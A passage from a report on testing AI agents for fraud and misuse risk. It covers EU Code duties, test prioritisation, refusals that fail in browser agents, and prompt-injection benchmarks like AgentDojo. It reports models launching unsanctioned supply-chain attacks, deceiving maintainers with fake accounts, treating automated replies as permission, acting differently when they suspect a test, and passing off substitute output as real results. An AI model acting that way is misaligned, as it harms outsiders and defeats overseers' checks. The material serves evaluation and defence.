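Samwald and colleagues list the ability to use tools, including operating a computer, among the capabilities that could be a source of systemic risk. They list access to tools separately, as an affordance, along with the release strategy, the degree of human oversight and the number of end-users, including those who reach the model through another product. Signatories must consider these sources when they identify risks, and their evaluations must cover affordances as well as capabilities.

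The strictest wording concerns elicitation. Signatories must keep the risk of under-elicitation as low as possible, along with the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by performing badly on purpose. They must at least match two things:

- the elicitation that the relevant misusers could manage;
- the model's expected use, with equivalent scaffolding or tools. Integrations that the signatory plans or is considering inform this, as do those it knows of for similar models, unless it can exclude a similar use of its own.

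A provider that plans to sell an agent with an email account therefore can't rely on a chat test. Its evaluators also need suitable access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. In its report to the Commission's AI Office, the provider must explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and how they will build it into systems. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out everything the model can do.

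If new tools or integrations materially undermine the case that the risks are acceptable, the signatory must update its assessment and report. If the signatory makes the change itself, it must finish the updated assessment before putting the change on the market.

None of this requires a separate test for every product. Under Recital (c), scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, and the duty to match expected use depends partly on what the provider knows. A provider that never asks its customers what they have built may therefore have less to match, which creates an awkward incentive not to ask.

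Impersonation fraud also isn't among the four risks that the chapter requires every signatory to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The last covers deception aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the examples they must consider include economic security. Fraud on a national scale could arguably qualify, but one forged invoice would not. A smaller developer can still use the chapter as a checklist. CSET suggested in 2025 that the chapter might shape expectations well beyond Europe.

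Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these providers. The Code remains voluntary, and a company may comply with the Act by other means. According to the Commission's explanation, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can request information, request access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce a risk, issue fines, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information. But it prefers to start with what it calls a technical compliance dialogue, and it expected to continue and perhaps intensify the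 dialogues it was already holding.

Providers have more time, until 2 August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which could apply to some products that other companies build on a model, now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

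### Whether a harder test can cover other channels

When one model has four forms, each with several possible tools and safeguards, there are too many configurations to test them all. One option is to test only the strongest configuration, with every tool on and every safeguard off, and treat the result as an upper limit for the rest. Government testers already work hard to find out the most a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute has a checklist for eliciting a model's full capabilities that covers prompts, scaffolds and the use of external tools.

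This reasoning holds for deliberate misuse because an attacker will use whichever method works best. Extra tools and missing safeguards only add to the methods he can choose from, so his best result can only stay the same or improve. If skilled testers with every tool and no safeguards can't carry out the harm, a criminal who has fewer tools and faces safeguards shouldn't be able to either.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that examining the model can settle most safety questions. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that gets someone to open a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project is due and that the details are in the link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model never sees. A model could refuse every such request only by refusing to write ordinary emails. They conclude that one has to specify the setting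 before asking whether an AI system is safe, and that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, in email scanners for example. In 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda made the related argument that cybersecurity evaluations of what a model can do don't capture real-world risk.

This situation is familiar in older branches of engineering. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out that safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads and speed limits (downstream work), whereas frontier AI researchers usually study dangers that don't depend on one application (upstream work).

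Narayanan and Kapoor are writing mainly about misuse, and they accept that some output, such as child sexual abuse material, is harmful in any setting. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help. That seems right, but it leaves open when a test of one configuration can substitute for a test of another.

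The argument about the attacker's best method justifies using a test of the strongest configuration to cover the others only if several conditions hold. The strongest configuration must use the same model as the others or a more capable one, and include every tool, data source and input they have. The testers must be at least as skilled and persistent as the attackers, and must have failed to cause the harm. The harm must also come from someone looking for the best method.

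Suppose the developer's testers run the agent without safeguards, and even with their best scaffold it loses track after 20 conversations with skeptical victims. The ordinary agent has the same model and tools, so it probably can't handle thousands of conversations either. The developer can then treat pathway 3 as covered until the model changes or someone builds a better scaffold.

The bound fails in the fraud example for several different reasons:

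- The strongest configuration succeeds. With its refusals removed, the model can certainly write a scam message. What matters then is whether the safeguards in each form hold, and the test switched those off.
- Another configuration has something extra. The shop's assistant in pathway 10 can read the shop's customer records, which no system in the developer's laboratory can do.
- The model is different. The cloud company may sell an older version that gives in to requests the current one refuses.
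- The harm is an accident. When the agent tells outsiders about the director's travel in pathway 12, nobody is choosing the best method. An agent with more tools might leak more often, or it might check who is allowed to see the calendar and leak less.
- The testers weren't good enough. A weak attempt at the strongest configuration bounds nothing.

Under the Code, a signatory may similarly rely on an earlier assessment of another model if it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, if the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and if no known difference in tools, safeguards or other features would materially increase the risk. The same conditions would work equally well for comparing two configurations of one model. The Code calls for testing both with the fewest safeguards and in the expected setting, so it favors neither side of the wider dispute.

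The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to build the strongest attack pipelines they can, as an early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. They deny only that the results establish whether a product is safe to release. They also say that a developer has little reason to build such a pipeline well, because the developer might discover a danger it can't fix, so they would prefer that outsiders lead the work.

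When the danger depends on a difficult skill, it makes sense for the developer to test the strongest configuration first. If the testers fail, that one test may cover several pathways. If they succeed, or if the danger is an accident, each configuration that matters needs its own test or one of the other four treatments.

### Ranking twelve pathways with five tests

Suppose the developer can afford five tests of equal cost. The table below ranks the pathways by a simple score. *Every number in it is invented* to show how the method works.

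The *added risk* is the chance of a serious fraud of this type in the first year, multiplied by the share of that chance due to the system. The score is the added risk times the loss times the chance that a test would change the decision. For pathway 3, the score is 5% × 60% × €10 million × 50% = €150,000.

| Pathway | Chance in a year | Share due to the system | Added risk | Loss (€ million) | Chance a test changes the decision | Score (€ thousand) | Treatment |
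|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Agent answers thousands of doubtful victims | 5% | 60% | 3% | 10 | 50% | 150 | Test |
| 4. Planted email triggers false payment requests | 4% | 50% | 2% | 5 | 60% | 60 | Test |
| 2. Fraud presented as a routine errand | 10% | 20% | 2% | 4 | 50% | 40 | Test |
| 8. Fraudster moves to the cloud version | 10% | 10% | 1% | 5 | 40% | 20 | Test |
| 5. Web page makes the agent forward private letters | 2% | 50% | 1% | 3 | 50% | 15 | Test |
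| 6. Attachment plants a false note in memory | 2% | 25% | 0.5% | 4 | 50% | 10 | Block |
| 9. Fake bank helpline | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 5 | 30% | 7.5 | Monitor |
| 11. Summary leaves out the new account number | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 3 | 40% | 6 | Block |
| 10. Shop's assistant reveals order details | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 2 | 40% | 4 | Monitor |
| 7. Messages obtained in innocent-looking pieces | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 2 | 20% | 2 | Cover by the test for 8 |
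| 12. Agent reveals the director's travel | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 1 | 20% | 1 | Accept |
| 1. Open request for scam messages | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 2 | 5% | 0.5 | Accept |

Pathway 1, which the existing test already covers, comes last. This type of fraud is common in the example, but the chat window adds little to what fraudsters can already do, and repeating the test would rarely change the decision.

The test for pathway 8 also covers pathway 7. In that test, staff measure whether messages from the cloud version, which lacks the filters, fool more people than the templates that fraudsters already copy. If they don't, messages from the same model with filters shouldn't either, however cleverly someone splits up the request. This works only if the cloud company sells the same version of the model; otherwise, pathway 7 needs a different treatment.

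The ranking is less exact than it looks because its inputs are guesses. Any score could well be ten times too high, and only pathway 3 would stay in the top five if its score were off by that much. Pathway 6 would overtake pathway 5 if its loss were €8 million instead of €4 million. The staff should be fairly confident about the top of the list and use their judgement to choose the last one or two tests.

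They should also check what the five tests have in common. None of them involves a product built by another company. The developer could reasonably use the fifth test for pathway 9 or 10 instead, because testing a kind of channel it hasn't examined may reveal more than a second test with planted instructions. It keeps pathway 5 here because that test can reuse most of the set-up for pathway 4.

If some tests took more places than others, the staff would divide each score by the number of places the test took. Suppose testing pathway 3 required paid volunteers and took three of the five places. Its score per place would fall to 50, still higher than pathway 2's, and the developer would have room to test only pathways 4, 3 and 2.

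### Adding up the risks that remain

Seven of the twelve pathways get no test of their own. Suppose the developer accepts any added risk of serious fraud below 2% a year. Each of the seven adds 0.5%, so each is well below the limit when staff look at it alone.

Together they don't. If the pathways are independent, the chance that a given one causes no serious fraud in a year is 0.995, and the chance that none of the seven does is 0.995⁷, or about 0.966. The chance of at least one is therefore

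1 − 0.995⁷ ≈ 3.4%

which is well above the limit. At most four such pathways can fit under 2%, since four come to 1.99% and five to 2.5%.

The pathways are assumed to be independent, but they may share a cause, such as one gang that tries all of them. Without that assumption, the chance of at least one fraud could be anything from 0.5%, if the frauds only happen together, to 3.5%, if no two ever happen in the same year. A shared cause makes it less likely that any fraud happens but more likely that several happen at once, which may be worse.

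The treatments in the table lower the total risk. If the blocks on pathways 6 and 11 work and the test for pathway 8 also covers pathway 7, four pathways remain, with a combined risk of 1.99%. This is barely under the limit and excludes any risk remaining in the five tested pathways. An unlisted pathway of the same size would also push the total over the limit. The developer needs either a stronger treatment for one of the four or a higher limit that someone is willing to defend.

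If each pathway has its own limit, staff can also split a large risk into smaller ones until every piece passes. The Code prevents the equivalent for systemic risks by requiring signatories to decide whether each identified risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. They must include a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation and safeguards that attackers get around.

### How many clean runs a test needs

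Tested channels still carry some risk because a test without failures doesn't prove that failures never happen. Suppose staff send the agent *n* planted emails and it ignores them all. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. To find it, set

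(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

and take logarithms, which gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a test produces no failures in *n* runs, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n*. Sixty clean runs therefore support a claim that the rate is below 5%, and 300 support a claim that it is below 1%. Twenty clean runs only rule out rates above about 14% (the approximation gives 15%). A single failure raises the bound to roughly 4.7/*n*, so after one failure in 60 runs, the rate could still be as high as about 8%.

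The rule holds only if the runs are independent. Sending the same planted email 300 times reveals very little about how the agent would respond to other emails. The runs also have to resemble what the agent will meet after release. An attacker who tries different wordings until one works isn't sending a random sample, so 300 clean runs on last month's attacks may provide almost no evidence of how the agent would handle that attacker.

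Experiments that compare people with and without the model have a similar problem. Vaccaro and colleagues object to treating the lack of a significant difference as evidence of safety, because a small study can easily miss a large effect. They want enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. To claim there is no such effect, researchers should have to show that any difference lies within limits they set in advance.

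The risk per year also depends on how many planted emails criminals send. If they send 10,000 in a year, a failure rate of 1% means about 100 successful attacks. To support a claim that the chance of even one success in a year is below 0.5%, the developer would need a failure rate of about one in two million, which would take around six million clean runs to show under the rule of three. No team will check that many runs properly. For a channel with that much traffic, the developer would do better to use the test to find weaknesses and rely on a block or a payment check to prevent a successful attack from causing a serious loss.

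## Testing what changes when the model can use tools

Two of the developer's five tests concern what the agent does with its own tools. In one, staff check whether it *will* carry out a fraud that a user presents as a routine errand (pathway 2). In the other, they check whether it *can* keep up thousands of conversations with doubtful victims (pathway 3). An agent with tools can also cause harm during a harmless job, as in pathway 12, where it reveals the director's travel while moving a meeting. These three problems need separate tests, because an agent can pass any one test and fail the others.

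### Whether refusals carry over from chat

Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests in conversation. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) tests whether those refusals survive when the same model operates a web browser. Its test set, BrowserART, has 100 harmful behaviours, each in a chat version and a browser version that differ as little as possible. For example, a request to write a blackmail message becomes a request to write it and send it to a particular address. In 47 of the behaviours, the harm is in the text that the agent sends or posts. In the other 53, the harm comes from a series of actions, such as repeated guesses at somebody's password, each of which may look innocent by itself.

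The researchers built 40 imitation websites for 77 of the behaviours so that nothing reached the public. The other 23 needed the real internet, and a researcher watched those runs, ready to step in. GPT-4o then judged whether each model had attempted the behaviour. Manual checks found both false positives and false negatives, but too few to change the main result.

When the researchers made the requests without a jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12 of the behaviours in chat and 74 as a browser agent. Agents built on the eight models they tested attempted between 10 and 74. When people reworded the requests to get past refusals, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98, and the agent built on o1-preview, an early reasoning model, attempted 63.

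Kumar and colleagues also tested whether long prompts alone make models refuse less often, since a browser agent's prompt often contains a lot of page content. They put about 25,000 tokens (fragments of words) of page content before the ordinary chat requests, and no model attempted more than 8 of the 100, so length was not the cause. The browser requests are also more specific than the chat ones, which this control doesn't address, but adding an email address and the name of a website seems unlikely to explain a gap of 62 behaviours.

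*AgentHarm* (2024), a test set from the same month, covers tasks in which the agent must call several tools in turn. The tools are simple stand-ins, and 30% of the tasks are private. The score reflects both whether the agent agrees to do a task and whether it can complete it. A jailbreak may get a model to agree but leave it unable to finish the task competently, and a plain count of refusals would record that as a serious failure. Mistral Large 2 reached a harm score of 82.2% without any jailbreak, according to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025).

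Results from 2025 are similar. The survey cites Chiang and colleagues, whose web agent complied with 46.6% of a set of malicious tasks, all of which the underlying model refused. It also cites Saha and colleagues, who found that jailbreaks succeeded 1.6 times as often, on average, when a model ran inside a coding agent. In projects with several files, about 75% of the attempts succeeded, and up to a third of the outputs were programs that would run without changes.

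Most of those models are now obsolete, and later products have done better, though unevenly. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can browse, run code and read files that the user connects. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that it refused 97% of disallowed financial tasks, such as gambling, but 89% of high-stakes ones, such as account transfers. Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent, refused 98% of the high-stakes tasks when it ran on the o3 model. On OpenAI's standard set of illicit chat requests, ChatGPT agent had a perfect score. But the chat and financial tests use different tasks, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure the effect of the tools.

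OpenAI says that its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests in agentic settings, including requests to commit fraud, more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but it compares two models that are both acting as agents. To find out whether a model that refuses a request in chat also refuses it as an agent, a developer has to test the same model in both settings.

### Whether tools add dangerous abilities

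A test of dangerous ability has to use a model that does not refuse, because otherwise the results will partly reflect refusals. OpenAI therefore ran its biology tests of ChatGPT agent on a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse. The tests checked whether the product had reached OpenAI's High level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

On 350 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, the agent with browsing scored no higher than earlier models. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than the other models but worse than the median expert. Browsing helped somewhat on questions about unwritten know-how that people usually learn only by doing the work.

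SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, came closest to isolating the effect of the tools. Eight of its members found the agent about as good as o3 on tasks that didn't depend on finding and combining sources, and better on tasks that did. In one test they chose ten very hard questions that required a thorough search of the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten attempts at the set.

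Ten questions provide only limited evidence. The 95% confidence interval for four successes in ten runs is about 12% to 74%, which includes o3's 15%. Choosing questions that o3 usually failed also biased the comparison towards the agent. The finding gets some further support from an apparent change to the product partway through testing. The agent began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning, without its usual searches and code, and scored lower than o3 on the questions that SecureBio tried during this period.

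Browsing also makes scores harder to interpret. If the answers to a test are online, an agent can find them without solving anything. OpenAI tried to exclude such cases, and one of its earlier results for o3 with browsing, 43% on the protocol questions, fell after further cleaning. For misuse, however, the ability to find things may be what matters, since a criminal can use an answer whether the model worked it out or looked it up. Evaluators should probably exclude answer keys, which exist only because somebody wrote a test, and keep any material that a real attacker could also find.

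OpenAI treated the launch as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could give a novice that much help. Earlier models were already close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that a series of small increases could add up to crossing it. Seven experts, who each spent three to five hours with the agent, thought it could considerably help graduate students and others with laboratory experience. They also found incorrect details that could set someone back by months. Treating the product as High triggered extra safeguards, and the case for releasing it then depended partly on those safeguards working.

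In computer security, a model can only give advice unless it has tools, so its abilities as an agent matter even more. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from tests on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

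The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network, so the result doesn't show what would happen to a well-guarded company. But all three models faced the same network from the same starting point, and only the newer two could get through it. A developer who puts a new model into an existing agent should therefore repeat the capability tests, even if the tools stay the same.

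### Harm that nobody asked for

Testers look for unrequested harm by giving a system legitimate work and recording what else it does. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI did this before the model's public release. The researchers gave Astra difficult hacking exercises and a list of the machines it was allowed to attack. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The researchers wanted to see whether the model would turn to a *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software the target gets from someone else. Here, that would mean deceiving the maintainers of a public software project who had no part in the exercise.

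Another AI model simulated the whole environment, following a written scenario and inventing the result of each command that Astra issued. The researchers ran each of the 100 scenarios five times, for up to 200 turns each time. Most runs began with a summary of earlier work so that the researchers could start late in a long task. They switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity.

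According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed its attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Astra created fake identities, and in some runs it posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. Many runs ended when it couldn't solve a simulated CAPTCHA or obtain a disposable email address, so a larger budget might have produced higher rates. However, Souly and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

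Clearer instructions greatly reduced violations. In the ten scenarios that had produced the most violations in early testing, Astra acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. Even if those 49 runs were independent, the true rate with the added sentence could still be almost 20%.

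In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. The fraud team should check what its software replies when the agent asks a question and nobody is there.

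OpenAI viewed the same model more favourably. Its system card describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and mentions a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post from the software security company Socket, criticises OpenAI for leaving the independent findings out of its launch announcement, although the system card includes them. Both assessments could be right, because a model might behave better than its predecessor in routine work but worse when it is stuck on a hard problem, the situation the institute's scenarios create.

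A follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), suggests that asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for watching it work. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attempted a supply-chain attack on the live internet during an AISI test in July 2026. The researchers recreated the moment before the attack in simulation and added increasing evidence that the person the model was about to deceive was real and uninvolved. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 increasingly said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with 16 pieces of added evidence. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

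Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said attacking would cause harm. This gap between what the models said and what they did depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in just three models. Still, a chat test that describes a situation and asks for a judgement would have missed much of the behaviour.

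In an office product, most unrequested harm would be more mundane. ChatGPT agent passed all eight of the manual tests OpenAI used to check for accidental disclosure of private data. By the calculation behind the rule of three, eight clean runs rule out only leak rates above about 31%. A developer that cares about pathways like the director's travel needs to test many more harmless tasks in which the agent has access to private information it has no reason to share.

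### Crossing tools with safeguards

Each of these studies covers part of what a developer needs to know. Kumar and colleagues compared chat with tool use but left the models' refusals in place, while the biology tests and the institute's simulations removed safeguards. In a *crossed design*, testers run the same tasks under all four combinations of tools off or on and safeguards off or on. The difference between the two tool settings shows how much more harm gets through when safeguards are on, and what the tools add to the system's ability when safeguards are off.

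The four combinations need a common measure of success, because the comparison is meaningless if a chat run counts as harmful when the model writes a scam but an agent run counts only when it sends one. For the fraud errand, staff could write 200 tasks, each about an invented office worker at an invented company. A run counts as harmful if it produces a payment request that a fraud investigator thinks would probably deceive that worker. In chat, the model has only the prompt, while the agent can also look up the worker's manager and current projects on an imitation company website, and it sends its message to a dummy mailbox. The investigator sees only the messages and doesn't know which system produced them.

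Suppose the results are as follows. *All the counts are invented.*

| | Tools off | Tools on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on | 6 of 200 (3%) | 38 of 200 (19%) | 16 points |
| Safeguards off | 90 of 200 (45%) | 150 of 200 (75%) | 30 points |

If *p*₁ is the rate with tools, *p*₀ the rate without them, and *n* the number of runs in each cell, the standard error of the difference is

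√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*]

In the row with safeguards on, this is √[(0.19 × 0.81 + 0.03 × 0.97)/200], or about 3.0 percentage points. The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

16 ± 1.96 × 3.0 ≈ 10 to 22 points

The same calculation for the other row gives an interval of about 21 to 39 points. Both intervals are far from zero, so the tools weaken the protection and also make the system more capable. A team that tested only the chat product with its safeguards on would have seen just the 3%.

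Because every task appears in both columns, staff can get a slightly narrower interval by counting the tasks whose result changed. Suppose that, with safeguards on, 34 tasks succeeded only with tools and 2 only without them. The standard error is then √[34 + 2 − (34 − 2)²/200] ÷ 200, or about 2.8 points, and the interval is about 11 to 21 points.

These intervals assume 200 different tasks. OpenAI similarly warns that its own intervals capture the randomness between attempts at the same problem but not all of the variation between problems. If the fraud team wrote only 20 tasks and ran each ten times, and half the variation in results came from differences between tasks, the effective number of runs would be 200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 36. The first interval would then widen to roughly 2 to 30 points, which is almost too wide to be useful.

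The table can also help explain why the count rose from 6 to 38 with the safeguards on. In chat, the safeguards let through 6 of the 90 frauds that the unprotected model could manage, or about 7%. In the agent, they let through 38 of 150, or about 25%. If they had worked as well in the agent as in chat, about 10 frauds would have succeeded, so 4 of the 32 extra successes come from greater ability and 28 from weaker safeguards. The split depends on the order of the calculation. Changing the safeguards before the ability attributes about 17 to the safeguards and 15 to ability. The safeguards account for more than half either way, so the developer should probably start by repairing them.

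The design treats the tools and scaffold as one package, so it can't show which part of the agent undermined the refusals. To find that out, testers have to analyse the agent component by component, as Capital One's *Why are web AI agents more vulnerable than standalone LLMs?* does. Unrequested harm also needs a different comparison, because a system without tools usually can't take the harmful action at all. Testers can vary the instructions instead, as Souly and colleagues did with their extra sentence about scope. They ran only the half of the design with the classifiers off, and thought the classifiers would probably have blocked much of what they saw.

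### How tests with tools mislead

An agent that fails to send a scam because it can't find the "send" button looks just like a safe one in the results. Kumar and colleagues guarded against this by first giving each agent ten harmless tasks. They left out results from another scaffold, SeeAct, because its agents couldn't complete all of these tasks. The fraud team could also write a harmless version of every harmful task that requires the same steps, such as sending a genuine payment reminder. If the agent completes only 60% of the harmless versions, its fraud results probably understate what it could do with a better scaffold.

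AISI also reports that raising agents' compute limits changes their measured capability. Mistakes in the set-up can inflate results. In the simulated company network, a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers had intended.

Imitation tools can also skew the results if the model recognises them as fake, and it is hard to predict in which direction. The model may do things it otherwise wouldn't because it believes nothing around it is real, and Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of Astra's behaviour. If it suspects that its conduct is being tested, it may instead behave unusually well. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be part of the reason Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never attacked in their recreation of the July incident. They left Astra out of that comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them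 to trust the result.

Testers can remove some of the clues that a model is in a simulation. The institute's researchers gave the simulating model tools for details it kept getting wrong, such as file fingerprints, and had it go back and correct a reply when the tested model noticed a mistake. No simulation will fool every model. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 made a similar claim about the real people it targeted in July.

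Some tests go wrong because the grader reads only the agent's final message. When ChatGPT agent couldn't install a biology program during SecureBio's tests, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's real results. A grader who saw only the answer might have credited it with a skill it hadn't shown. Missing harm that did occur is a more dangerous error. An agent could send ten scam emails and then finish with an apology and a refusal. When the behaviour being tested was an action, Kumar and colleagues gave their judge the agent's reasoning and its descriptions of what it did. Those descriptions can still be wrong, so the best evidence is the state of the test environment afterwards, including which messages reached the dummy mailbox and which files changed.

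Finally, as in the GitHub incident, tools that are harmless separately can be harmful together. In July 2025, a team from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent. The team at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

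The same is true of the fraud errand. Looking up someone's manager and sending a message about an invoice are each innocent, so staff might find nothing wrong if they test the browser and the email tool separately. An agent with five tools has ten pairs of tools, so staff can write tasks for all of them. With twenty tools there are 190 pairs, so it makes sense to begin with the read-and-send pairs staff picked out when they listed the pathways.

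## Testing what reaches the model through its tools

The developer's tests for pathways 4 and 5 concern indirect prompt injection, in which a planted email makes the agent send false payment requests or a web page makes it forward private letters. Tests built on harmful user requests can't detect these attacks, because the user is the victim and asks for nothing harmful.

### Why a model may obey what it reads

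A language model takes in one stream of text. In an email agent, the stream contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools return, including emails from strangers. The scaffold can label each part, but the labels are also text. Training can make the model much more likely to follow the user than an email, but can't guarantee that it will. As Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AgentDojo*, models have no formal way to tell instructions from data.

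Older software has a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for a name or a date. Programmers can guard against this by checking that each entry fits a strict format. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that such checks don't work reliably on ordinary language, which has no strict format.

An agent also can't ignore every instruction it reads, because a user may ask it to follow some of them, such as the steps in a colleague's email for booking a trip. AgentDyn, one of the test sets used in *StepGuard* (2026), includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent that ignores all of them will fail some of its tasks.

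### How to build a test

Such a test needs a legitimate task, a planted instruction, a bad outcome that software can detect, and separate scores for the user's task and the attack. AgentDojo has all four and is a good design to copy. It simulates an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, all filled with dummy data. A *user task* is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill. An *injection task* is what the attacker wants, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. The software puts the attacker's instruction somewhere an outsider could realistically write, then gives the agent the user task.

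AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The office suite has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, Slack has 21 and 5, the travel agency 20 and 7, and the bank 16 and 9, so the number of test cases is

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

After each run, fixed code checks whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a model as the grader, because an instruction that hijacks the agent might hijack the grader too. They report three scores:

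- *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- *Utility under attack* is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without any harmful side effect.
- *Targeted attack success rate* is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

The scores have to be separate because an agent that does nothing is safe from hijacking. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a filter, PromptGuard, that discards any email or document it flags. Under one attack, it blocked slightly more than a rival defence, but the agent using it finished only 16% of its users' tasks.

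In these tests too, a model may seem to resist an attack when it is only unable to carry it out. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, possibly because weaker ones followed the attacker's instructions but failed at the task. One injection task required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details. The agent often did one of these but never both. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo also gives agents the injection tasks as direct requests, which shows whether they can do them.

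For pathway 4, the fraud team could write 20 ordinary office tasks and five attacker goals, which makes 100 pairs. One goal would be to get the model to email a colleague in finance, asking for a payment to an account whose number appears only in the planted email. Software can then search the outgoing mail for that number. For pathway 5, staff could put an invented project name in the private letters, then search for that name and encoded forms of it in everything that leaves the test environment.

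### New attacks and repeated attacks

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, used AgentDojo to test an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time. The institute and its British counterpart then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which they were not designed for.

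Both tests used the same model, so the 11% mainly showed that it could resist attacks its developer might already have known about. A team that runs only a public set of attacks should expect a similar error, though perhaps a smaller one.

The institute also repeated its attacks on five injection tasks. These ranged from sending an untrusted recipient a harmless email to sending everyone the user was meeting that day a personalised phishing email, which is close to pathway 4. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. Rates differed widely between tasks, and CAISI advises looking at each one, because a low rate for stealing all of a user's files may matter more than a high rate for sending a harmless email.

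### Why the number of attempts matters

Repeated attempts add up in the same way as the risks from the untested pathways. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

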